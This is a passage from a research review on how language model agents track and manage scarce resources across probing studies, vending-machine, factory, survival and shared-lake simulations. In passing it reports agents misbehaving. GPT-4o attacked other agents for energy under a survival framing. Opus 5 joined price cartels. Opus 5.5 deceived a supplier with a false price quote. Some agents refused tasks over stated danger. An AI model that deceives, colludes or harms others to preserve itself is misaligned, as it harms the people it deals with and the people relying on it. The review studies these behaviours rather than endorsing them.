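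The map results come from a probe that is a small neural network. A linear probe got only 39 percent of squares right, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But their linear probe would have done poorly with almost any encoding. Its inputs were the activations and the coordinates of one square, and it could only add their contributions. The activations could therefore make "goal" more likely on every square, but could not move the goal from one corner to another between grids. The distance probes did not need coordinates, and the linear one did about as well as the neural network.

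The distance to the goal is again an estimate of need, because the agent did not have to ration its steps. Walls matter most for bottlenecks, since they determine which squares every route has to cross. The decoded maps showed walls too poorly to tell whether the model represents a gap in a wall as the only way through, though it may represent walls in a form that these probes missed.

One version of the task contained a bottleneck, a locked door between the agent and the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts, but the researchers had told it in the prompt that it had to get the key first. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key 17 percent of the time. The researchers tested only behaviour in this version, so there is no evidence about how the model represents a door it has to open.

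### Which tool call holds up the others?

When agents use software tools, one call often depends on another. A customer service agent, for example, might need to look up a customer's ID before it can find an order. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether a linear probe could recover these links from the activations of Qwen3 32B. They counted a link when text from one call's result reappeared in the input of a later call.

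The probe scored 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A prediction based only on the order and number of calls scored 0.792, which means much of the probe's apparent success comes from order alone. For calls connected only through other calls, the probe scored 0.986 and the order-based prediction scored 0.823, but the two probe scores are hard to compare because the second task has easier negative examples. The probe had no advantage over call order in a benchmark where the agent planned all its calls at once.

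The probe seems to respond more to the pattern of links than to the values passed along them. Swapping one valid ID for another had no detectable effect on the decoded links, while replacing a tool's response with an empty one changed them substantially.

Sun and Kazakov did not test whether the model represents which call is a bottleneck for the others. Counting how many later calls depend on each one would show only which result the agent used most. If the agent could have found the customer's ID from either an email address or an order number, neither lookup is a bottleneck, even though everything afterwards depends on the one it chose. The probe also reads activations from the ends of both calls, when the agent has already acted on the link. A test for bottlenecks would have to probe the agent before it chooses, and compare cases with and without a second way to get the ID.

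### Information that goes unused

Sun and Kazakov also copied activations between runs whose links differed. This slightly shifted the probe's reading at a later call but never changed the agent's next call. Similarly, when Arghal and colleagues copied a single layer's activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, none of 456 moves changed.

These failed edits do not show whether the model uses the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere. When Arghal and colleagues copied all the layers at once, the move always changed. But copying every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so this result does not show which representation matters.

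Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items. In six open-weight models, a linear probe on an early layer gave the exact count 69 to 96 percent of the time. Editing the count at the last token of the prompt almost never changed the answer. In three of the models, shifting the count at every item from the middle layers onward changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item the edit added. Those three models use the count, but their answers apparently don't depend on the copy at the last token.

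An agent without a budget display has to count what it has used. Across 205 models, Dai and Fan found that exact counting typically failed at around 50 items, and reasoning made no difference for the typical model. Past that point, the early layers of six models still contained a rough signal of the count, but it no longer led to a correct answer. Agents can avoid much of this problem by numbering their steps in writing. An unwritten tally, such as the number of tokens used so far, may be harder to keep.

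### Money, health and remaining budgets

No published study appears to have probed a language model agent's internal representations for its money, health, inventory or remaining budget, or to have edited those representations to see whether the agent spends differently.

Probing an agent's activations for its remaining budget would not prove much if the agent can read that budget in the text, as agents like those in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* can. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which probes language models for geometric constraints, gives the same warning about information already present in the input.

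Two older experiments suggest that such an edit is feasible, though neither gave the model a supply to manage. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) replaced a model's activations for one beaker of liquid in a story with activations from a story in which someone had emptied that beaker. The model then continued as though the beaker were empty. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) pushed activations in the direction of larger numbers, and the model gave a larger answer in up to 73 percent of cases.

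The closest recent finding is about how a model reacts to scarcity. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions, and finds that they influence its behaviour, including how often it cheats on tasks. The direction for "desperate" becomes active in response to a message from someone with no savings and an eviction notice. In an example from Anthropic that MarketNews reproduces, it also becomes active late in a coding session, when Claude recognises that it is using up its token budget. This is only one example, and the direction is not a measure of remaining tokens, since it also responds to the eviction message.

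The same study offers a method for a better test. It changed the dose of a painkiller in a message, kept the other words the same, and measured how the emotion directions responded. Someone could change an agent's remaining budget in the same way, then keep the budget fixed and change the size of the job. A representation of scarcity should respond to both changes when the budget is tight, and to neither when there is plenty left. If editing that representation made an agent with plenty of tokens start to conserve them, that would be good evidence that the agent uses it.

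## How do language model agents manage stock, energy and shared supplies in long simulations?

In *BAGEN*'s warehouse task, researchers set the limits after the runs had ended, so running short had no consequences for the agents. But in other simulations, a shop with empty shelves loses sales, and an agent that uses up its energy stops running.

Researchers have tested existing language models in these simulations without first training them there, so the results reflect what the models already knew. That knowledge could come from RL on other tasks or from human writing about shops, factories and survival. The prompt also helps, because it usually describes the limits. Changing the story while keeping the arithmetic the same is one way to separate these influences. An agent that responds only to scarcity should behave the same way in both versions.

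### Twenty vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. An earlier test, Vending-Bench, has a single machine. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. Orders reach a shared warehouse in about three days, but the goods can't be sold until someone takes them to a machine, and each visit costs 35 yuan. The agent also pays rent on everything in the warehouse, and products expire after 30 or 90 days. Its score is its final cash plus the value of its unexpired stock at cost.

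For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule-based controller. It decides how much to stock with a textbook formula, the newsvendor ratio:

q = cost of running short / (cost of running short + cost of overstocking)

If each missed sale of a drink loses 3 yuan of profit and each leftover costs 1 yuan, q is 0.75, so the controller stocks enough to meet demand three times out of four. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales and refills the machines weekly. When it orders, it accounts for its current stock and the deliveries on the way. It also chooses products by their past sales and tests small price changes.

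| Agent | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Shelf space filled | Quality of product choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.99 |
| Rule-based controller | 211 | 65% | 1.03 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.66 |

The last column compares the expected profit from the agent's products with that from a good reference selection. Each model ran three times in the same simulated world. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the controller, and none of the other 12 runs did.

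Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 were limited by the stock in their machines rather than by cash. The balance could fall below zero without interest or any other penalty, and the agents were told this in the prompt. Claude's machines were completely empty on 25 percent of machine-days, and both agents left machines empty while the warehouse held products for them. Moving a crate into an empty machine would have brought in sales, so these agents had little to gain from adding more crates to the warehouse.

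Visits were too cheap to explain this. The real machines the simulator is based on each sold about 12 items a day, so a weekly visit would add roughly 0.4 yuan to the cost of each item. DeepSeek's agent rarely let a machine run empty, but it chose weaker products and sometimes made visits that could not recover their cost. For example, one campus machine earned 5 yuan of gross profit between visits on consecutive days. At that rate, it would take about a week to cover the cost of a visit, yet the agent added only four items on the second day.

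### Errors in ordering and in learning from mistakes

Shi and colleagues also read through the runs to see what went wrong. In one, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them had not sold at all in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one of them when the agent ordered another 80. In another Kimi run, the agent saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and planned 49 transfers to machines. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse had too little of the particular products requested, a shortage that the total did not show.

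GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a mistake and then repeated it. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four places when only three units were left. After this was rejected, it sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it attempted the same four transfers and made the same correction. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common such errors are.

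In 13 of the 15 runs, the agents' assets also grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. Changes in the season or in accumulated stock might explain the slowdown, but it gives no sign that the agents' overall policies were improving.

The prompt gave the agents a lot of help. It listed every cost, and a daily report showed how full each machine was and how long ago someone had visited it, so Claude's agent did not have to discover that its shelves were empty. The prompt also included the fact that fuller machines sell faster. The controller has no specific rule for this effect, which may partly explain why GPT-6.1 Sol, with its much fuller shelves, came out ahead.

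The models have probably also read about inventory management, since the newsvendor formula dates from 1951, but most of them did worse than a short program that applied the formula consistently. The study did not test other framings, such as clinics that need medicine instead of vending machines, so it cannot show how much the agents relied on familiar ideas about running a shop.

### The limiting input in a factory

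A factory's output depends on its slowest stage, so improving any other stage doesn't increase it. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tested whether agents could build working production lines by writing Python programs in Factorio, a video game in which players mine ore, smelt it and assemble the products into more complex goods. In one setting, the agents started with all the machines they needed for 24 separate tasks, most of which required making 16 units of some product per minute. In the other, they had to build the largest factory they could.

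The first results come from models released in 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best but completed only 7 of the 24 tasks. It could automate mining and smelting. In the open-ended setting, it researched electric drills, which helped raise its production score from about 200,000 to 300,000. Even the best models had trouble coordinating more than six machines when a product needed more than three ingredients. The later conference version by Hopkins and colleagues, which has 33 tasks, reports that agents in the open-ended setting also failed to automate electronic circuits.

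The game labels each machine with its current problem, such as having no fuel or missing ingredients, but the cause may be several stages earlier. For instance, a machine might lack iron plates because a furnace lacks ore, and the furnace might lack ore because a conveyor belt leads to the wrong place. Hopkins and colleagues did not measure how often agents found the limiting input, but they observed that agents tended to check whether each machine was working and neglect how the machines were connected. The agents often repeated one fix many times or broke parts of the factory that had been working.

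Newer models can do more of this. According to the release notes for version 0.3.0 of the *Factorio Learning Environment*, the strongest models of September 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, completed some of the harder half of the tasks for the first time. In a sample run, the agent had to make 16 gear wheels a minute. It calculated that this takes 32 iron plates and that one drill mines 30 units of ore a minute, so it needed two drills. It also calculated that one assembling machine could make 90 gear wheels a minute, far more than necessary. Two drills would supply 60 units of ore, enough for only 30 gear wheels a minute, so the agent had correctly identified ore as the place where it needed more capacity. Later, storage chests blocked its conveyor belts.

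The agent may have known these rates from players' writing about the game, and it was given the target in the task. Some successes also required less planning than they seem to. Agents often carried materials by hand or filled chests with supplies instead of automating the whole chain. The final test runs for 60 seconds without the agent, so a chest with 32 iron plates would be enough to pass the gear wheel task even if no new iron arrived. Scores for the leading models of 2026 do not appear to be available.

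### Running out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Unlike agents in business simulations, which need supplies to meet a goal, these agents had no assigned goal in the main experiments. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reaching a food source adds 50.

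The prompt still suggested that survival was at stake. It said that an agent whose energy drops below zero will die and that agents can "attack and kill" others to take their energy, and it instructed each agent to describe its thoughts and feelings. A model trained on many survival stories could easily have continued the prompt as another such story.

When food was plentiful, GPT-4.1 mini agents eventually stopped moving. By then they had ample energy and could not use it to reproduce, because the population had reached its cap. Stopping was sensible, unlike the behaviour of the agents that kept collecting useless keys. GPT-4o agents in the same conditions kept exploring.

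To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent could last about 20 steps if it stayed still or 10 if it kept moving. It could see only two squares in each direction, so searching for food was a reasonable risk. In many trials, the two agents searched together until both died. In other trials, one agent attacked the other or gave it some energy. The researchers then repeated the trials with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt.

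| Model | Trials with attacks | With the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The other three models never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

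Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it dropped when an extra sentence presented the situation as a game. That sentence didn't change the amount of energy or how much each action used, so the drop, if real, shows that GPT-4o was responding to the description of the situation as well as to the shortage. This fits the researchers' view that models absorb survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, but the experiments do not separate that influence from the effects of later training.

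Some agents also abandoned an assigned task because of a stated danger rather than a shortage of energy. In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents to collect treasure within 20 steps and warned them that the only route crossed a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both cases. These refusals provide little evidence about how agents manage a supply.

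### Paying for every token

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made the agents' own reasoning use up their energy. Each of five open-weight models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters starts with a supply of energy and pays for every token it generates:

C = 0.015 × T × √S

Here T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. Processing a thousand tokens uses 30 units of energy for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and shut down when their energy reaches zero. The study's prompt gives them survival as their main motivation and maximising energy as a further goal, so they did not have to come up with either aim.

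When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 days, while the 8-billion-parameter model lasted 14 days on average and the 9-billion-parameter model only 5. In another version, where every model used energy at the same low rate of 0.015 per token, no model shut down. If the models were economising, they should have written less when each token used more energy. Dividing the energy each model used by its rate per token gives a rough test of this.

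| Model | Price increase from flat to size-based | Tokens per day at the flat price | Tokens per day at the size-based price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 2 times | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2 times | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 times | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 times | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 times | 10,200 | 10,000 |

The prompt included the price, but tripling it had almost no effect on how much Qwen3.5-9B wrote. The AppWorld agents trained only for success also ignored their budgets, but they lost nothing by overspending. Here, overspending shut down the two larger models in every run. Hansen and colleagues suggest that larger models may write more because their training used longer chains of reasoning. A habit formed in training could be hard to change by stating a price in the prompt.

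The agents did adapt in another way. Each prompt contained a record of the agent's last ten days. The hardest questions made up 38 percent of attempts with this record and 57 percent without any history. Agents apparently used their past failures to judge which jobs were worth the risk. They learned this from the prompt during the run, without any change to their weights.

In a cooperative version, each agent's goal was to maximise the group's total energy instead of its own. Agents that had never donated energy began to do so, and Gemma4-E4B spent 29 percent of its turns donating. Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, usually to restart them after they had shut down. But in this version those models earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so on average the donations were a poor way to increase the total. The agents behaved more as if they were rescuing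 colleagues than maximising the group's energy.

### Sharing a lake

An agent can use a shared supply carefully and still run out if other agents overuse it. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tests this with a group of agents who fish in the same lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units, and each round the agents choose how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to that limit. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

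When the lake is full, the group can take 50 units without reducing the next round's supply. Every unit beyond that reduces the next round's supply by two. Small mistakes compound, so a group that takes 51 units each round instead of 50 starts the next five rounds with 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 units, and empties the lake in the sixth round.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original GovSim study found that only a small fraction of models sustained the shared resource, and that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. GovSim uses the same arithmetic for a lake, a pasture and a river shared by factories, which helps to separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of the story. It can also tell agents what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to take. This hint gives agents much of the reasoning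 that the simulation is meant to test, and *Theory of Scene* removes it.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) varied how scarce the fish were. Five agents each need 7 fish a round, or 35 in total. An agent that catches too few draws on its savings and drops out permanently when those are gone. In half the runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition.

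| Supply | Catch the lake can finally sustain | Lasted 12 rounds, no laws | Lasted 12 rounds, with laws | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 72.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | 32.5 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Insufficient | 28 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The columns on starvation count only runs that also lasted all 12 rounds. Without laws, more than a quarter of the groups failed to last even when the lake could easily feed everyone. The declining supply is the best test of planning. Averaged over the 12 rounds, it provides exactly enough for five agents, but they have to save some of the early surplus. Only 5 percent of the groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

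In the insufficient-supply setting, the lake provides 7 fish too few each round, exactly one agent's needs. The agents often proposed laws that would have closed the gap by removing a member. Laws that named the person to be removed made up 17 percent of all proposals, but fewer than 2 percent of them passed. Many agents could therefore see that the group needed to consume less but would not act on it. When Rehm gave the group 100 units in a common fund, enough to cover a gap of 7 for 14 rounds, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and the agents almost stopped proposing removals.

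Letting the models reason at length also raised that share to 27.5 percent. All 11 successful groups had removed members. More reasoning may help less elsewhere, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that stronger reasoning has not reliably led to cooperation in related experiments.

Rehm also separated the effect of scarcity from the effect of framing. Agents voted on a law that would remove either themselves or another member, while Rehm varied the description of the fish supply and the notes added to the prompt, some of which appealed to the agent's duty to the community or to its own interests. Across five versions of the prompt, approval of the agent's own removal differed by at most 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 points under fatal scarcity. The agents were therefore sensitive to the shortage, but one sentence in the prompt could decide whether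 they responded by giving up their place or keeping it.

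## Does the skill grow with general capability?

Of the five language models that ran 20 vending machines in *AutoVend*, only GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than a short program with a stocking formula. Perhaps skill with scarce resources simply improves as models become more capable. But capability can grow in several ways, and people call all of them scaling:

- developers train a larger model of the same family;
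- a newer generation replaces an older one;
- the same model thinks for longer before it acts;
- developers train a model on more tasks, or on more varied ones.

Most of the public evidence compares model generations. A new generation usually differs from the last in size, thinking and training at once, so we cannot tell from a higher score which change caused it.

### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. The agent finds suppliers through a search engine, orders by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Its score after 2,000 messages is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. One person who had never seen the task played for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $907, while the other seven models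 finished with less than the person did.

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded how many units of each product remained and how many it sold per day, and it identified a rise in sales at weekends. This is close to budget awareness. But in the same run, when the machine ran low, it often ordered new goods even though it had stock in storage.

Other runs broke down completely. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed a delivery had arrived before it had, so it could not fill the machine. It then decided the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account. On average, every model stopped making sales before the run ended. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's memory filled up.

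A model that avoids such collapses will earn far more, even if it values cash and stock no better than before.

### Rising balances, with setbacks

The successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and counts only the final bank balance, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Suppliers may now cheat the agent, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

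The leading balance rose from about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.7 held the record in June with $10,937, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. A straight line through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much as Astra did.

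A line through record balances leaves out newer models that did worse, so it can only go up. The results are more mixed when each model is compared with its predecessor. The balances come from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Older model | Balance | Newer model | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
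| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | GLM-5.3 | $8,164 |

The difference between the two GLM models is well within the variation between runs. The clearest setback was Opus 4.8, which did much worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 often let its machine stand mostly empty, accepted about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Of these, only leaving the machine mostly empty is plainly a failure to manage a scarce resource.

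A separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts competing agents at the same location. Balances in this version are a weaker measure of any one agent's skill, because they also depend on its rivals and on whether the agents fix prices. Price fixing can earn an agent more money without any improvement in how it manages its stock. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. In one game, Opus 4.8 agreed to a cartel and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34 percent.

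### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen even faster. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent that same month.

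Moves matter in these games, mainly because of the scoring. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a human baseline. On a level that people finish in 10 actions, an eleventh action lowers the score from 100 to 83 percent, while a 31st lowers it only from 11.1 to 10.4 percent. The value of a saved action therefore changes during play, like a shadow price. But the official prompt tells the agent only that it is playing a game and should win, without mentioning that extra actions lower its score.

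Official runs also stop once an agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. An agent that slow would score about 4 percent on the level anyway, so the cutoff barely affects the results. The games have their own action limits, and at least one gives the player three lives. The technical report doesn't describe any energy supply that the player has to manage, and it doesn't separate games by how tight their limits are.

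An agent can also save actions just by understanding the game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels when its reasoning was preserved between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. Most of the rise in scores since March probably comes from models understanding more games, and little of it from models rationing moves more carefully. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits scores more than planning does.

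The scoring also changed after launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline moved from the second-best human result to a more typical one, which makes high scores easier to get. This change cannot account for much of the increase. Scores grow with the square of the baseline, so even doubling the baseline would only raise a score of 0.5 percent to 2 percent.

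### Longer thinking and larger models

More thinking helped GPT-6 Astra a lot on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes from turn to turn, but made almost no difference when the software preserved the model's full reasoning.

| Thinking effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
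| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Much of the apparent benefit of thinking in the middle column may thus come from compensating for poor memory. Thinking also reduced the total cost, from $49,791 for the run without thinking to $26,098 for the notes-only run at maximum effort.

On Vending-Bench 2, more thinking effort sometimes made results worse. Opus 4.8 did much better at high effort than at maximum effort. At maximum, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context window sooner and forced the software to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result. If so, the extra thinking used up the agent's scarce memory. Thinking effort hardly mattered for Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model stayed well below Opus 4.7 at every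 setting.

Evidence about size alone is thinner. The original Vending-Bench included four pairs of larger and smaller models from the same family and generation:

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Sonnet, $2,218 | Haiku, $373 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro, $594 | Flash, $572 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Pro, $274 | Flash, $338 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, $335 | GPT-4o mini, $582 |

The larger model earned more in two pairs and less in the other two. Only the gap between the Claude models is convincing, because each model had at most five runs and results varied widely between runs. Among current models, GPT-6 Sol earned 93 percent as much as GPT-6 Astra at about an eighth of the cost, though price is only a rough guide to size.

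The best evidence on training still comes from the small games with keys and shields, where agents adjusted to scarcity once it varied enough during training. More training without that variation can have the opposite effect. The AppWorld agents rewarded only for success used their steps less efficiently than the untrained model. Developers of leading models publish too little about their training tasks for others to run the same comparison on those models.

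A newer model's higher score may also partly reflect familiarity with the test. In one ARC test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number-to-colour code without being given it, which suggests that it had seen such puzzles in training. Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper during its run, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article. This did not help Fable 5.2 much, since it ranked only twelfth.

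### What else raises a balance

According to Andon Labs, the top models on Vending-Bench 2 tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, either by negotiating or by finding better suppliers. A model can do both without being any better at deciding what is scarce.

One of Opus 5.5's runs illustrates how much supplier prices can affect profit. The agent was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The second supplier matched the false quote. If a machine sold 20 sodas a day at $2.50 each, the lower price would raise its yearly profit after the daily fee by a third, from $7,665 to $10,220, with the same sales and shelf space.

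An agent can also score well on total profit by not spending. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money within 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The model may have judged correctly that advertising wasn't worth the money, or it may just have done little.

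### Why other tests look flatter

The narrower tests give weaker evidence of growth than the rising totals do. In the landmark study, larger models were barely better at answering questions about a problem's whole structure, and *BAGEN* found a correlation of only about 0.35 between success at a task and estimates of its remaining cost.

The answer format explains part of this, since models are much worse at naming a landmark than at recognising one. But progress can still show in the harder format, where o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o mini.

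Leaving out frontier models could also have affected the results. The landmark study stopped at 27 billion parameters, and anyone who had stopped testing ARC-AGI-3 in March would have concluded that models could not play it. But missing frontier models cannot explain *BAGEN*'s result, because its five models included Opus 4.7, which was then among the best at running the vending machine. Opus 4.7 estimated its remaining costs less accurately than GPT-5.2 Instant did.

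Incentives fit the pattern better. A vending machine agent is told to maximise its money, while a model's training may never have rewarded it for using fewer tokens on a task. The AppWorld agents learned to use fewer steps only when using too many reduced their reward. Still, a clear goal in the prompt is not enough, as Opus 4.8's empty vending machine shows.

Finally, these tests may measure separate skills. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 but ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, where it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion that the situation was a test may explain some of this. But learning to estimate costs on one task also helped *BAGEN*'s small models little on another. Separate skills and uneven incentives could both explain the results, because a model could develop each skill only as far as its training rewarded it.

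### Varying only the scarcity

Researchers could test whether the skill itself grows by changing how scarce one resource is and keeping everything else the same. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends this kind of controlled variation for studying how models adapt their reasoning. A few budget experiments already come close. In one, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about the same amount when the energy deducted for each token tripled. But these experiments cover too few models to show a trend.

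A small vending task would work. Suppose the machine has room for 40 items and the agent stocks it once for the week. A chocolate bar costs $0.50 and brings a profit of $0.75. An energy drink costs $2 and brings a profit of $1.50. Everything sells, prices are fixed, and only the starting cash varies.

| Cash | Best purchase | Profit | Value of an extra $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 bars | $15 | $4.50 |
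| $50 | 20 bars, 20 drinks | $45 | $1.50 |
| $100 | 40 drinks | $60 | $0 |

With $10, cash is taut and bars are better because they earn more per dollar. With $100, space is taut and drinks are better because they earn more per item. The researchers would offer the agent a $3 loan at various fees and record the highest fee w it accepts at each level of cash. If λ is what the loan is really worth, the slope

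s = Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)²

measures how closely the agent's decisions follow the shadow price, where λ̄ and w̄ are averages over the three levels. An agent that follows it exactly has a slope of 1, and one that always pays up to $2 has a slope of 0. An agent that pays up to $3.00, $2.25 and $1.50 has a slope of about 0.32, so it responds in the right direction but only a third as strongly as it should. The researchers should report the average error as well, since an agent that overpays by a dollar every time also has a slope of 1.

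The task is short enough that memory hardly matters, and it involves no bargaining. Arithmetic still matters, so each model should also calculate the profit from purchases that the researchers choose. If a model's slope improves while its arithmetic stays the same, the improvement is in judging scarcity. Rewriting the task so that a clinic buys medicines would show how much the model relies on what it has read about shops.

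Researchers could then test each kind of scaling separately by comparing several sizes of one open-weight family, successive generations, and one model at different thinking efforts. To test the effect of varied training, they could train two copies of a model on the same number of vending weeks, giving one copy $50 every time and the other amounts that vary between $30 and $70. They could then compare the two copies' slopes when both have $10 or $100.

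## What does the evidence imply for predicting which ways of thinking AI systems will share?

If agents with different designs and histories all learn to track what is scarce, other shared habits of thought may be predictable too, because some habits help with most goals in most environments and training strengthens whatever helps. Separately trained systems should therefore end up with the same habits. This would be convergent cognition, the tendency of separately trained or evolved systems to represent and solve problems in the same ways. Other shared habits might include gathering information before committing to a plan, checking before an irreversible step, and working backward from a goal.

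The agents that hoarded keys show one way such predictions can fail, since they learned a simpler habit that earned nearly as much reward. Generalizing from reasoning about scarcity to other habits is also risky. Researchers study scarcity because they already expect it to matter, so finding that agents learn to reason about it is weak evidence about habits that researchers had less reason to expect.

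### Shared summaries of the world

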